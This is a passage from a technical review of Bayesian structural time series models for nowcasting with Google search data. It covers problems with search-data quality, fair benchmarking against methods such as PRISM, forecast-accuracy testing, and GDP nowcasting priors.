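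The quality of search data also changes over time. Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their flu-related search data rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024 and stayed high. Adding the raw search data made their forecasts of US flu hospitalizations less accurate. After they grouped similar terms, smoothed the series without using future values and removed trends, search data improved accuracy by 58 percent nationally and 24 percent at the state level. Raw data would probably do less damage in BSTS because spike-and-slab selection could drop a series that is mostly noise, but the model would then lose any signal in that series.

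Google also sometimes changes its search data for past dates. Earlier researchers had found a jump in searches for "pregnancy" at the start of 2011, when Google changed how it assigned searches to places. When Moon and Barlev repeated the query years later, the jump was gone. In November 2023 they saw worldwide spikes and dips on October 30 for nearly every term they checked, but these were gone from data downloaded on later days. A forecaster with a deadline may not be able to wait for such errors to disappear.

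### After Google Correlate

With Google Trends, a researcher enters a search term and gets a time series. Google Correlate let researchers enter a time series and get search terms, which they had told Google they wanted to do, according to infoDOCKET's *A New Datamining Tool* (2011). Google Research's *Google Correlate expands to 49 additional countries* describes the tool as a way to generate new hypotheses and cautions that correlation does not imply causation.

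When Google added other countries to the tool in December 2011, it also cut the US sample to match the size of theirs. According to Google's FAQ, quoted in *Google Correlate(TM)*, this could noticeably increase the variance of less popular queries. The same upload could therefore have returned a somewhat different set of 100 queries before and after the change.

Google closed Correlate in 2019, so nobody can now regenerate the lists for claims, retail sales or gun checks. Researchers can still download search data for "unemployment office" and the other queries that Scott and Varian named. But the slides list only five of the 100 candidates for claims, and a predictor's inclusion probability depends on the other candidates, so an exact replication would need the original files.

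Djorno and colleagues found a partial substitute for Correlate. They started with 161 flu terms that earlier researchers had obtained through Correlate, then added the related queries that Google Trends suggests for "flu", for about 500 terms per state. Related queries share a subject with the starting word, whether or not they track the target series. Using them makes a coincidental match like satellite radio less likely, but this method would also miss a useful predictor that nobody thought to look for.

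In July 2025 Google announced an official API for Google Trends data (Google, 2025). It keeps values on a consistent scale across requests, so a forecaster with access can add each new week to an existing file. But the API covers only the last 1,800 days, which in December 2026 reaches back to the end of 2021. That excludes the recessions of 2007–2009 and 2020, which would be the most useful periods for estimating how searches track layoffs.

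Google also restricts access to the interface, which it describes as an alpha version, and asks would-be testers to apply. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) had no access when they wrote *GoogleTrendArchive*, so they collected their data with a program that visited the website instead.

The website is still the main public source for older data, but its data are weakest in the early years. Moon and Barlev advise starting in 2011 where possible, because values from 2004 to 2008 vary more and contain more zeros. Starting in 2011 would exclude the entire recession on which Scott and Varian's result for initial claims depends.

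## How is the model used as a benchmark, and what makes the comparison fair?

Much of the later evidence on BSTS comes from researchers who propose a different method and use BSTS as a benchmark. They usually report that their method has lower error. How much that result means depends on whether they gave BSTS the same data and set it up as carefully as their own method.

### The usual procedure

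PRISM, a penalized regression for nowcasting jobless claims, came with an unusually complete comparison. *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* sets out steps that most such studies follow at least in part:

1. Fix the target and the predictors. BSTS and PRISM both received the raw weekly claims and Google Trends series for the same 25 search terms.
2. Move through the test period one week at a time. At each date, rerun every method on the data available by then and store its nowcast. The first test covered 2007 to 2016.
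3. Divide each method's RMSE and MAE by those of a naive forecast, which here was the last published figure.
4. Test whether the gap between two methods is larger than chance would produce.
5. Repeat the exercise on later data without changing any settings. PRISM's developers froze its specification at the end of 2016 and tested it on 2017 to 2019.

PRISM had lower errors than BSTS in both periods.

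Dividing a model's error by the naive forecast's error lets a reader compare series measured in different units. It doesn't make all studies comparable, because the naive forecast is much easier to beat for some series than for others. It misses every holiday swing in raw claims but is already close to the best guess for seasonally adjusted claims, so a relative RMSE of 0.6 would be far more impressive for the adjusted series.

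### Why researchers choose BSTS

The free bsts package handles one series at a time, and *The mbsts package* (2021) describes a free R package that handles several at once. Rerunning someone else's method hundreds of times is tedious, so researchers probably choose many benchmarks because ready-made code exists.

BSTS also accepts the rival method's predictors, so a researcher whose method uses a hundred search terms can give BSTS the same ones. The two exponential smoothing packages in the PRISM study could not take any such predictors. Because BSTS produces a full predictive distribution, researchers can compare prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. In their survey, Besher and colleagues class Bayesian models among those that learn uncertainty as part of the forecasting model, whereas other methods add it to a finished forecast.

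BSTS is also used as a benchmark because it is well known. Work that cites Scott and Varian's 2015 chapter ranges from forecasts of Chinese tourist numbers to studies of Bitcoin's price, and a researcher proposing a new use of search data would have to explain leaving BSTS out.

GDP studies more often use an autoregression or a dynamic factor model as a benchmark than BSTS. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) compares its nowcasts of Singapore's GDP growth with those from a random walk, an autoregression on three past quarters and a dynamic factor model. *Nowcasting of the economic dynamic in the Dominican Republic* (Quiñonez Wu and Santana Jimenez) reviews similar work, including an International Monetary Fund study that used a first-order autoregression and a New Zealand study that used an autoregression and a factor model. Factor models handle "jagged edge" data more easily than bsts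 does, and central banks already know them well. *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* does include the original BSTS, alongside an autoregression, because its own model extends BSTS.

### What has to be equal

For a fair comparison, BSTS and the competing method should have the same information on the same date. In the Dominican study, BSTS and two penalized regressions used 276 variables, while a neural network used card payments, an interest rate and sales volumes. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data when comparing BSTS with the network.

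Models given the same data can still both benefit from hindsight. PRISM's developers obtained their 25 search terms from Google Trends on January 11, 2018, a year after the specification was frozen, and used them for nowcasts going back to 2007. Since BSTS used the same terms, the ranking may well hold without hindsight, but both models' errors are probably smaller than a forecaster would have achieved at the time. Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019), in *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, were stricter. They drew up a new list of Google Correlate queries each January, and gave Google only the values of the economic series for periods that had already passed.

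The methods should also have the same chance to learn from recent data. Schmidl (2015), in *On the Predictive Performance of Bayesian Structural Time Series-Models*, nowcast German online and mail-order sales using 63 shopping categories from Google Trends. He fitted every model once, on data up to June 2011, and predicted the next 41 months. The model with search data received new searches each month, while the baseline, BSTS without predictors, apparently had to extrapolate from June 2011 throughout. The baseline's mean absolute error was 14.6 index points, against 8.9 with search data. A real forecaster would have had more recent sales data, because the statistics office publishes each figure after about a month. A baseline updated monthly with those figures would have been much harder to beat.

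It seems fairer to offer both methods the same history and let each use as much of it as suits it than to always require identical windows. The researcher should choose the windows before the test. PRISM, for example, estimates its regression on the latest 156 weeks but uses 700 weeks to estimate the seasonal pattern. Limiting BSTS to 156 weeks would leave it with three observations for each seasonal effect.

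Unequal tuning is the easiest way for a comparison to become unfair to the benchmark. PRISM's developers tried a range of values for its discount factor, which gives older weeks less weight, and chose its penalties by cross-validation (repeatedly predicting held-out parts of the training data), but they ran BSTS with the default settings of the bsts package. The package has no default trend or seasonal pattern, so "default settings" doesn't identify the model they ran.

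Even the prior settings that researchers call defaults differ. Niesert and colleagues used a prior weight $\kappa$ of 1 and an expected model size of 5, following Scott and Varian's 2014 article, while the R documentation gives 0.01 and 1. With 100 observations and 60 candidate predictors, the g-prior formulas give a predictor with a $t$-statistic of 4 an inclusion probability of 0.96 under the first pair of settings and 0.34 under the second. A model that beats BSTS under one pair of settings might therefore not beat it under the other.

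Finally, the researcher has to choose the specification before seeing the test errors. If ten versions of a model are equally good and chance moves each one's test RMSE independently by about 3 percent, the best of the ten will look about 4.6 percent better than the average. Many published gains are no larger than that. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (2025) reports the set of BSTS components with the lowest RMSE for each index and forecast horizon. This is legitimate if the RMSE comes from the training sample, where the study says it chose its settings. If the RMSE came from the test period, BSTS would have the same unfair advantage that new methods often have.

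### Locating the gain

A new method can outperform the benchmark because it models the trend and seasonal pattern better or because it makes better use of the predictors. A researcher needs a sequence of comparisons to find out which. The relative RMSEs below are invented.

| Method | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1.00 |
| BSTS without predictors | 0.75 |
| BSTS with predictors | 0.65 |
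| New method without predictors | 0.70 |
| New method with predictors | 0.55 |

The new method beats BSTS by 0.10 with predictors and by 0.05 without them, so only half of its lead comes from using the predictors better. A paper that reported only the first and last rows would show a gain of 0.45, and readers might credit all of it to search data, even though 0.30 comes from modeling the series' own past.

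Few studies report every step of the comparison. The PRISM study tests PRISM with and without search data but tests BSTS only with it, so a reader can't tell how much BSTS gained from the 25 search terms. The bsts package can fit models without predictors, so the study could have included that test.

For consumer sentiment, the apparent gain from search data depends heavily on the benchmark and on whether the model is tested on months it has not seen. With data to 2016, Niesert and colleagues found that BSTS with Google's search categories had a gain over a first-order autoregression similar to Scott and Varian's 14 percent. Compared with BSTS without those categories, the gain was only 4 percent. Both comparisons used models fitted to the whole sample. On months the model had not seen, search data cut the mean absolute error by less than 1 percent. Most of the original 14 percent was therefore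 probably due to the trend.

### Testing the difference

One method can have the lower average error by luck. The test that most authors use comes from the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. For each period it takes the difference between the two methods' losses,

$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t}),$$

where $L$ is the squared or absolute error, method 1 is the benchmark and method 2 is its rival. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

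$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{\omega}/n}}, \qquad \hat{\omega} = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{m}\hat{\gamma}_k.$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ periods earlier, and $m$ is the number of lags included. If the methods are equally accurate, the statistic is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, so values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level.

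Suppose the new method's absolute error is on average 3 thousand claims smaller over 100 weeks, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 15 thousand. Without autocorrelation, the standard error is $15/\sqrt{100} = 1.5$ and the statistic is 2.0, which is just significant. Now suppose each difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Counting one lag doubles $\hat{\omega}$ from 225 to 450. The standard error rises to 2.12 and the statistic falls to 1.4, with a p-value of about 0.16.

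If the correlation halves at each lag (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on), as in a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5, including all the lags triples $\hat{\omega}$, and the statistic is only 1.15. The hundred weeks then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Differences in loss can be correlated over time even when forecast errors are not, because large errors come in clusters. Search data make this likely. The usual advice to count no lags for forecasts one step ahead is based on the errors, which shouldn't be correlated if the forecast is good. Suppose a method with search data is better by 30 thousand in each of ten consecutive recession weeks and exactly as good in the other 90. The average difference is again 3 thousand. With no lags the statistic is 3.3, which looks like strong evidence. With nine lags it is 1.1, which better reflects that the whole advantage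 comes from one event.

A single p-value doesn't show when the gain in accuracy occurred. The PRISM supplement (*Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*) also reports the running total of the difference in squared errors, which rises steadily if the advantage is general and jumps if it comes from one episode.

The test also has a problem when one model contains the other, as BSTS with search terms contains BSTS without them. If the terms are useless, the larger model will tend to forecast slightly worse because it must estimate coefficients whose true value is zero. A modest gain is therefore stronger evidence for the search data than the statistic suggests. Attolico uses a related test by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, which compares forecasting methods as the researcher runs them, including their estimation error. Giacomini and White derived it for estimation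 windows of limited length, but Attolico's window expands over time.

### Results against other statistical methods

Apart from the PRISM study and the work on GDP, published comparisons of BSTS with other statistical methods are few and uneven. Only one of those below uses BSTS as the benchmark, while in the others it is the method being tested.

| Study | Target | BSTS settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
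| Schmidl | German online and mail-order sales, 41 months | Local level, 63 search categories, one fit | MAE 8.9, against 10.8 for stepwise regression and 14.6 for BSTS without predictors |
| Schmidl | 3,003 series from the M3 forecasting competition | Best of up to ten specifications by in-sample error, no predictors | Third by one error measure, first by another |
| Niesert and colleagues | Unemployment in five countries, 2012–2016 | About 60 search categories, $\kappa = 1$, expected size 5, expanding window | RMSE relative to BSTS without predictors: UK 0.88, US 0.95, Canada 1.00, Japan 1.02, Germany 1.08 |
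| Niesert and colleagues | Consumer prices and consumer confidence, same countries and years | Same | Between 0.98 and 1.03, and no better than without predictors in nine cases of ten |
| Quiñonez Wu and Santana Jimenez | Dominican monthly index of economic activity | Trend, slope, seasonal pattern, 276 variables | Lower RMSE than an ARIMA model |
| *Multivariate Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (2018) | Several correlated series | A separate BSTS for each series, as the benchmark | Worse than one joint model, better than ARIMA with predictors |

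The benchmark in the Dominican study was an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. It had no search data, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from BSTS or from the 276 variables. The paper also describes an earlier study of Dominican tourism that used more benchmarks. In that study, BSTS with search data beat both a state-space model without predictors and a vector autoregression, which forecasts several series from the past values of all of them.

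Schmidl's comparison with stepwise regression is fairer than the one with his baseline, because both methods used the same categories and were fitted once on the same 90 months. Stepwise regression, which adds or removes one predictor at a time until a score stops improving, selected ten predictors, while most BSTS draws included about three. The BSTS nowcasts were closer to the published figure in 27 of the 41 months. They also varied less from month to month, which Schmidl attributes to model averaging.

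The M3 result concerns ordinary forecasts, up to 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years ahead for yearly ones, so it provides little evidence about search data. It does show that the trend and seasonal parts are a respectable benchmark. The procedure was also sound, since the software picked each specification from errors in the fitting period. BSTS scored 13.40 on symmetric percentage error, behind a simple method called Theta at 13.01 and the commercial program ForecastPro at 13.19. On absolute error relative to a naive forecast's error in the fitting period, BSTS scored 2.19 and Theta 2.20, practically a tie. Another entrant, Robust-Trend, came last on the first measure and fourth on the second, so a researcher free to choose the measure afterwards could present quite different conclusions.

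Niesert and colleagues' test of search data is the most careful in the table. They conclude that the data help nowcast unemployment but not prices or confidence, plausibly because people know whether they have lost a job but have little idea of this month's inflation rate. They report better unemployment nowcasts in four of five countries as measured by mean absolute error, but by RMSE only the UK and the US show clear gains.

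Google Correlate made matters worse for the other two series. Niesert and colleagues checked 89 US queries for each series and found that the correlation fell by more than half after the fitting period for 48 of the consumer confidence queries and 77 of the price queries, but only one of the unemployment queries ("spider solitaire"). For Canadian consumer confidence, adding categories and queries cut the RMSE by 7 percent when the model was fitted to the whole sample but raised it by 6.5 percent on new months. Even real gains are hard to confirm with only about 50 test months. In the earlier example, halving the sample to 50 lowers the statistic from 2.0 to 1.4, before any allowance for autocorrelation.

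The table leaves out papers that cite BSTS but don't run it. For example, Li, Ahani and colleagues (2021) cite BSTS in the introduction to *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts*, but the models they ran are all versions of PRISM, some with Twitter data. By then PRISM had become the method to beat. A gain over PRISM in their four five-year windows would imply a gain over BSTS only if PRISM's lead over BSTS held in the same weeks with the same data, which they did not test.

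## How far did PRISM beat it on US jobless claims, and why?

PRISM's RMSE on US initial claims was 16 percent lower than BSTS's for 2007–2016 and 46 percent lower for 2017–2019. The second gap is so large mainly because BSTS did badly in that period, and nobody appears to have published the tests that would show why.

### How PRISM works

PRISM stands for Penalized Regression with Inferred Seasonality Module. The Harvard statistician Samuel Kou and three co-authors published it in 2021 in *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*. Each week the method nowcasts raw claims in two stages.

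The first stage applies a standard procedure called STL to the latest 700 weeks of claims, more than 13 years, to separate the seasonal pattern from everything else. STL alternates between estimating the seasonal part and smoothing what is left to estimate the trend, and it gives outliers less weight. For each of those weeks, it produces a seasonal part, $s$, and a seasonally adjusted part, $d = y - s$.

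The second stage is a regression on 52 weeks of each part and on this week's Google index for 25 search terms:

$$\hat{y}_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{52} a_j\, d_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{52} b_j\, s_{t-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{25} \beta_i\, x_{i,t}.$$

Suppose the constant is 15 thousand claims, last week's adjusted figure was 210 thousand with a coefficient of 0.9, and the seasonal part a year ago was 40 thousand with a coefficient of 1. If one search term has a value of 30 with a coefficient of 0.5 and all other coefficients are zero, the nowcast is 15 + 189 + 40 + 15 = 259 thousand claims.

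The equation has 130 coefficients and PRISM estimates them from only 156 weeks, so it uses the lasso. The coefficients minimize

$$\frac{1}{156}\sum_{k=1}^{156} w^{k}\,(y_{t-k}-\hat{y}_{t-k})^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_j |a_j| + \sum_j |b_j| + \sum_i |\beta_i|\Big).$$

PRISM chooses the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The discount factor $w$ is 0.985, which halves a week's weight every 46 weeks and leaves the oldest week in the window with about a tenth of full weight. PRISM repeats both stages every week. When it trains on a past week, it uses the seasonal split estimated from the data available that week, so the regressors contain no information from later claims.

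With PRISM, the analyst doesn't have to choose a form for the trend. Its developers start from a broad family of state-space models that includes Harvey's structural models. They prove that, given the seasonal part, the expected value of this week's claims in any of these models is a linear function of past claims and current searches. PRISM estimates that function directly instead of estimating shock variances and running a Kalman filter.

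PRISM also reverses the usual regression by modeling searches as dependent on claims, because people search after losing a job. As a result, last week's searches add no information once the forecaster has last week's claims. In BSTS they still affect the forecast, because the filter subtracts their estimated effect from last week's claims before it updates the level.

### Errors before the pandemic

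Besides BSTS, the study mainly compared PRISM with BATS and TBATS, two exponential smoothing methods that use only past claims. BATS combines a variance-stabilizing transformation with a trend, a seasonal pattern and autocorrelated errors. TBATS describes the seasonal pattern with sine and cosine waves. The table gives nowcast errors relative to the naive forecast and also expresses them in numbers of claims.

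| Method | Relative RMSE, 2007–2016 | RMSE in claims | Relative RMSE, 2017–2019 | RMSE in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.493 | 24,900 | 0.497 | 13,900 |
| PRISM without search data | 0.647 | 32,700 | 0.550 | 15,400 |
| BSTS | 0.588 | 29,700 | 0.921 | 25,700 |
| TBATS | 0.711 | 35,900 | 0.699 | 19,500 |
| BATS | 1.002 | 50,700 | 1.064 | 29,700 |
| Naive forecast | 1 | 50,551 | 1 | 27,941 |

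In 2007–2016, BSTS came closer to PRISM's accuracy than any other rival. It beat TBATS and the version of PRISM without search data. An older model that used only the search term "jobs" did much worse than the naive forecast, with a relative RMSE of 1.281.

Claims were much steadier in 2017–2019, and the naive forecast's error fell by 45 percent. The errors of PRISM and TBATS fell by about the same proportion, so their relative RMSEs barely changed. The BSTS error fell by only 13 percent, so its relative RMSE rose. In that period, its error was 32 percent higher than that of TBATS, which used no search data.

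Search data also helped PRISM less in the second period, cutting its RMSE by 10 percent, compared with 24 percent in the first. This fits the earlier evidence that searches help mostly in recessions.

PRISM's lead over BSTS is unlikely to be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano p-value is 0.7 percent for the first period and about 0.003 percent for the second. Part of the first-period lead came from the weeks of the financial crisis, though. *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* reports in its supplement a major gain for PRISM in 2009, during the crisis. By mean absolute error, which gives those weeks less weight, PRISM's lead over BSTS in 2007–2016 was 12 percent instead of 16.

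The study compared only point nowcasts. PRISM's 95 percent interval is the nowcast plus or minus 1.96 times the RMSE of its last 52 nowcasts. It contained the published figure in 96.6 percent of weeks in 2008–2016 and 97.1 percent in 2017–2019. This interval widens only after large errors, whereas a BSTS interval can widen as soon as searches surge. The study does not report coverage for the BSTS intervals, so it does not show whether that advantage is real.

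### The surge of 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic shutdowns sent claims to record levels, and the naive forecast missed by almost two million on average over the three weeks to April 4. PRISM's developers divided the weeks ending March 21 to July 18 into six three-week windows.

| Weeks ending | PRISM | BSTS | TBATS | Naive RMSE in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21–April 4 | 0.684 | 0.543 | 1.862 | 2,362,454 |
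| April 11–25 | 0.257 | 0.838 | 0.432 | 932,295 |
| May 2–16 | 0.607 | 0.910 | 0.425 | 488,192 |
| May 23–June 6 | 0.538 | 0.749 | 1.497 | 232,074 |
| June 13–27 | 0.574 | 1.009 | 4.496 | 59,761 |
| July 4–18 | 0.629 | 1.327 | 1.817 | 105,392 |

BSTS was the best method in the first window, when an early figure was most valuable, though its RMSE was about 1.3 million claims. PRISM beat it in every later window, and by July BSTS was less accurate than the naive forecast. The article says PRISM led in five of the six windows, but its table shows four, because TBATS led in the first half of May.

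Averaging the squared errors of the equally long windows gives an RMSE over all 18 weeks of about 646,000 for BSTS and 680,000 for PRISM, so BSTS is slightly ahead. PRISM is clearly ahead on mean absolute error, with 354,000 against 428,000 for BSTS. The RMSE depends almost entirely on the first three weeks, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general.

PRISM's developers attribute its lead in the later windows to its adapting its equation to a "new regime", which is plausible, but they did not test it. They don't explain why BSTS led at first. The reason may be that PRISM's lasso pulls every coefficient toward zero, and a coefficient that is somewhat too small adds little error in an ordinary week but a lot when searches multiply. The wide slab prior in BSTS barely shrinks the coefficients that the model includes.

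### Tuning and hindsight

The developers chose PRISM's discount factor because it gave the most accurate nowcasts for 2007–2016, the same period they used to compare PRISM with BSTS. The supplement reports how PRISM performs under other settings, which bounds how much the choice could have mattered.

| Version of PRISM | Relative RMSE, 2007–2016 |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.493 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.495 |
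| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0.540 |
| No discounting | 0.515 |
| Two-year window | 0.540 |
| Four-year window | 0.502 |
| Simpler seasonal decomposition | 0.496 |
| Penalty on squared coefficients | 0.543 |
| No search data | 0.647 |

Every version of PRISM that uses search data beats BSTS's 0.588. Hindsight in choosing PRISM's settings therefore can't explain its lead, although it may have widened that lead slightly.

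According to the article, the developers froze the specification at the end of 2016. But one version of the supplement, which includes a list of search terms drawn up in January 2018, gives 0.99 as the default discount factor, so they seem to have settled on 0.985 after that. The change improved the RMSE for 2007–2016 by only 0.002, so the 2017–2019 test is still fair in practice.

It is unclear how much better BSTS would have done if it had been set up as carefully as PRISM. PRISM's developers ran BSTS with its default settings, and neither their article nor its supplement lists the trend, seasonal pattern or priors. The software released with the article doesn't supply these details either. *Penalized Regression with Inferred Seasonality Module* (Yi, Kou and Ning, 2020) documents functions that rerun PRISM for 2007–2020 and compare it with the naive forecast, but none that runs BSTS. The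 README for CRAN's *PRISM.forecast* also covers only PRISM.

Raising the expected model size in BSTS probably wouldn't have helped much. The default of 1 gives each of the 25 search terms a prior inclusion probability of 0.04, while PRISM used 6.2 terms in an average week. But Scott found no gain in accuracy when he raised the expected size to 5 for the same series.

### Why BSTS fell behind after 2016

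PRISM's developers credit its accuracy to four features: weekly training on a rolling window, the lasso penalty, the flexible seasonal decomposition and the use of several search terms at once. Their experiments give each feature some support, but they tested removing features only from PRISM and reported no variants of BSTS. For the years in which BSTS fell behind, the only feature they tested removing was the search data.

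PRISM's developers refitted BSTS every week too, so weekly refitting can't explain the difference. The rolling window is a better candidate. PRISM drops or discounts old data, while the coefficients in Scott's package are fixed by default, so BSTS would have averaged over old and new search habits. PRISM's developers point out that all 25 search terms entered its equation at some time and later left it. This is weaker evidence of changing habits than it looks, because the list includes "ny unemployment", "nys unemployment" and "new york unemployment", and the lasso can swap such similar terms even when people's searches haven't changed. The developers also found that the treatment of old data had only a small effect, with PRISM's RMSE rising by about 4 percent without discounting and by 2 percent with a four-year window.

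A second possible explanation is that BSTS assumes the variance of the level is constant, so a sample that includes the recession could make the model react too strongly to noise in calm years. As a rough check, suppose the level variance in a local level model is really a tenth of the noise variance, which calls for a gain of 0.27, but the model assumes it is half and uses a gain of 0.5. The filter equations imply that this raises the RMSE by only about 3.5 percent.

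Both effects look too small to explain a gap of 46 percent. The seasonal pattern seems a likelier explanation, because it accounts for most of the movement in raw claims. In 2017–2019, PRISM without search data removed 70 percent of the naive forecast's mean squared error, TBATS removed 51 percent, and BSTS removed 15 percent. A structural model with a working 52-week pattern should do far better than 15 percent on its own.

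This could have happened because the model had no seasonal component, which the package doesn't add by default, or because it had too little history to estimate one. Each five-year Google file has its own scale, so PRISM's developers kept training and prediction inside one file. If they fitted BSTS only to claims from the same span, it had between three and five observations for each of the 52 weeks. The article doesn't specify.

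Neither account is complete, because BSTS had a mean squared error 65 percent lower than the naive forecast's in 2007–2016, presumably with the same setup. Searches about unemployment are seasonal too, so they may have made up for a weak seasonal component while they followed claims closely, though this is a guess. The data could also have become worse in a way that hurt BSTS more than PRISM, which would fit the noise in Google Trends but not obviously its timing.

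Running BSTS without search terms would help distinguish between these explanations. If its error for 2017–2019 fell, the search terms were making the predictions worse. If the error stayed near 0.92, the problem was in the trend or seasonal part. Scott reported 20 seconds per fit, so refitting for each of the 156 weeks would take less than an hour. Testing four versions, with and without search terms and with a long and a short history, would take about three and a half hours.

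### The missing forecasts for later weeks

The study also forecasts claims one, two and three weeks after the current week, but its tables give no BSTS results for those weeks. *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* explains that the R package can predict only when the user supplies the predictors, and search data for future weeks are not yet available.

That limit applies to a model that pairs each week's claims with the same week's searches, not to BSTS in general. In his post on the package, Scott first forecasts initial claims 12 weeks ahead using only a trend and a seasonal pattern, and his *Package {bsts}* has a similar 12-step example without predictors. PRISM's developers ran their method without search data, so BSTS without search data would have been a natural comparison.

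BSTS could also have used search data in its forecasts. To forecast one week ahead, the analyst pairs each week's claims with the previous week's searches, which are always available in time. PRISM does the equivalent by estimating a separate regression for each forecast horizon.

The search terms would have mattered less at these horizons. In 2007–2016 they cut PRISM's error by 24 percent for the nowcast but by 9 or 10 percent for later weeks, and in 2017–2019 the cut for later weeks was only 2 or 3 percent. A forecast comparison would therefore have mostly tested the trend and seasonal parts, which would have helped to locate the fault in BSTS after 2016.

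### Reruns by others

Li and colleagues came closest to a replication. They tested PRISM on national claims with nearly the same search terms, after dropping those with too many missing values. The table gives the nowcast RMSE, measured in claims, for the four overlapping five-year spans they used.

| Span | PRISM without search data | PRISM with search data |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 28,058 | 21,046 |
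| 2012–2016 | 16,318 | 18,359 |
| 2014–2018 | 15,985 | 14,127 |
| 2016–2020 | 15,083 | 13,821 |

The last two errors with search data are close to the 13,900 that PRISM's developers found for 2017–2019, so PRISM's accuracy in calm years seems reliable. The error for 2016–2020 is far too small to include the weeks of the pandemic surge. The benefit of search data is less consistent, since it cut the error by 25 percent in the first period but raised it by 13 percent in the second.

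Li and colleagues also tried adding moving averages and rates of change of past claims to PRISM. Without any search data, this version had an RMSE of 14,013 for 2016–2020, within 2 percent of PRISM with Google's data. A benchmark that models the past values of a series well can therefore nearly match one that uses search data, at least in calm periods.

No one seems to have published a rerun of BSTS on these weeks. The R package for PRISM includes the claims and the search data in their original five-year files, so anyone could do one.

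## How well does it nowcast GDP, and which changes improve it?

GDP is hard to nowcast with BSTS because there are so few observations. Search data since 2004 cover only about 90 quarters, and a model with a separate coefficient for each month of each indicator can easily have more coefficients than quarters.

Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2020), in *Developments on the Bayesian Structural Time Series Model*, tested the original BSTS on US GDP growth and got poor results. They then replaced the prior on the trend's variances, let the data determine the number of predictors, and tried a different kind of prior on the coefficients. A revised version, with more data and a stricter test, appeared online in August 2022 as the journal article *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*. The best of the new models had errors up to 40 percent lower than those of the original BSTS.

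### A trend that can stop moving

In the original BSTS, the prior density for each trend variance approaches zero as the variance approaches zero, so any slope in the model drifts a little. With only about 60 quarters of data, the estimated trend includes some of the noise.

Kohns and Bhattacharjee adopted a remedy by the statisticians Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter and Helga Wagner, who rewrite the trend so that each standard deviation appears as an ordinary regression coefficient. Statisticians call this the non-centred form. To derive it, start from the local linear trend and write each shock as its standard deviation times a standard normal variable, $u_t = \sigma_u\tilde{u}_t$ and $v_t = \sigma_v\tilde{v}_t$. Adding up the slope shocks gives

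$$\delta_t = \delta_0 + \sigma_v\tilde{\delta}_t, \qquad \tilde{\delta}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\tilde{v}_s.$$

The level is its starting value plus all the slopes and level shocks so far:

$$\mu_t = \mu_0 + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\delta_s + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}u_s = \mu_0 + t\,\delta_0 + \sigma_u\tilde{\mu}_t + \sigma_v\tilde{A}_t,$$

$$\tilde{\mu}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\tilde{u}_s, \qquad \tilde{A}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\tilde{\delta}_s.$$

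The paths $\tilde{\mu}_t$ and $\tilde{A}_t$ have a fixed scale. Once the sampler has drawn them, the trend is a regression on a constant, time and the two paths, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the coefficients on the paths. Suppose trend growth starts at 2 percent, the initial slope is zero and $\tilde{\mu}_t$ takes the values 1, −1 and 0. If $\sigma_u = 0.5$ and $\sigma_v = 0$, trend growth is 2.5, 1.5 and 2 percent. If both are zero, it stays at 2 percent.

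The coefficients can have a normal prior centered on zero, $\sigma \sim N(0, V)$. They can be negative because reversing the signs of both $\sigma_u$ and $\tilde{\mu}_t$ leaves their product unchanged. The implied prior density for the variance rises without limit near zero instead of falling to zero. With $V = 0.1$, which Kohns and Bhattacharjee use, about 13 percent of the prior probability falls on standard deviations below 0.05. Draws never equal zero exactly, but they can be very close to it if the data favor a small value.

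This form also makes it possible to test whether a component moves at all, using the Savage–Dickey density ratio:

$$B = \frac{p(\sigma = 0)}{p(\sigma = 0 \mid y)}.$$

If the data make zero less plausible than it was under the prior, the denominator shrinks and $B$ rises above 1, which favors a moving component. For US GDP growth, the draft reports a $B$ of 3.74 for the level and 0.29 for the slope. Because the target is already a growth rate, a moving level means that long-run growth has shifted over time. The value for the slope favors a constant slope by about 3.4 to 1.

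That is moderate evidence, but it fits the earlier doubts about giving a growth rate a drifting slope. It also suggests that the original BSTS started at a disadvantage. The bsts package lets an analyst choose a local level with no slope, which might have recovered part of the gain without a new prior.

### Learning how many predictors matter

The final US data set contains 15 macroeconomic series and 37 search series, which become 156 columns with a coefficient for each month of the quarter. Under the bsts default of one expected predictor, each column has a prior inclusion probability of 1/156, and the prior probability that more than five belong in the model is about 0.06 percent. If twenty indicators each carried a little information about GDP, the model would need very strong evidence to include them all.

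Kohns and Bhattacharjee treat the inclusion probability $\pi$ as unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Averaging over $\pi$ makes every model size equally likely in advance:

$$P(\text{size}=k) = \int_0^1 \binom{K}{k}\pi^k(1-\pi)^{K-k}\,d\pi = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

The Gibbs sampler then updates $\pi$ in every round. If $k$ of the $K$ predictors are currently in the regression, it draws the new $\pi$ from a Beta distribution with mean $(1+k)/(2+K)$. With 20 of 156 predictors included, each predictor's prior inclusion probability in the next round is roughly 13 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

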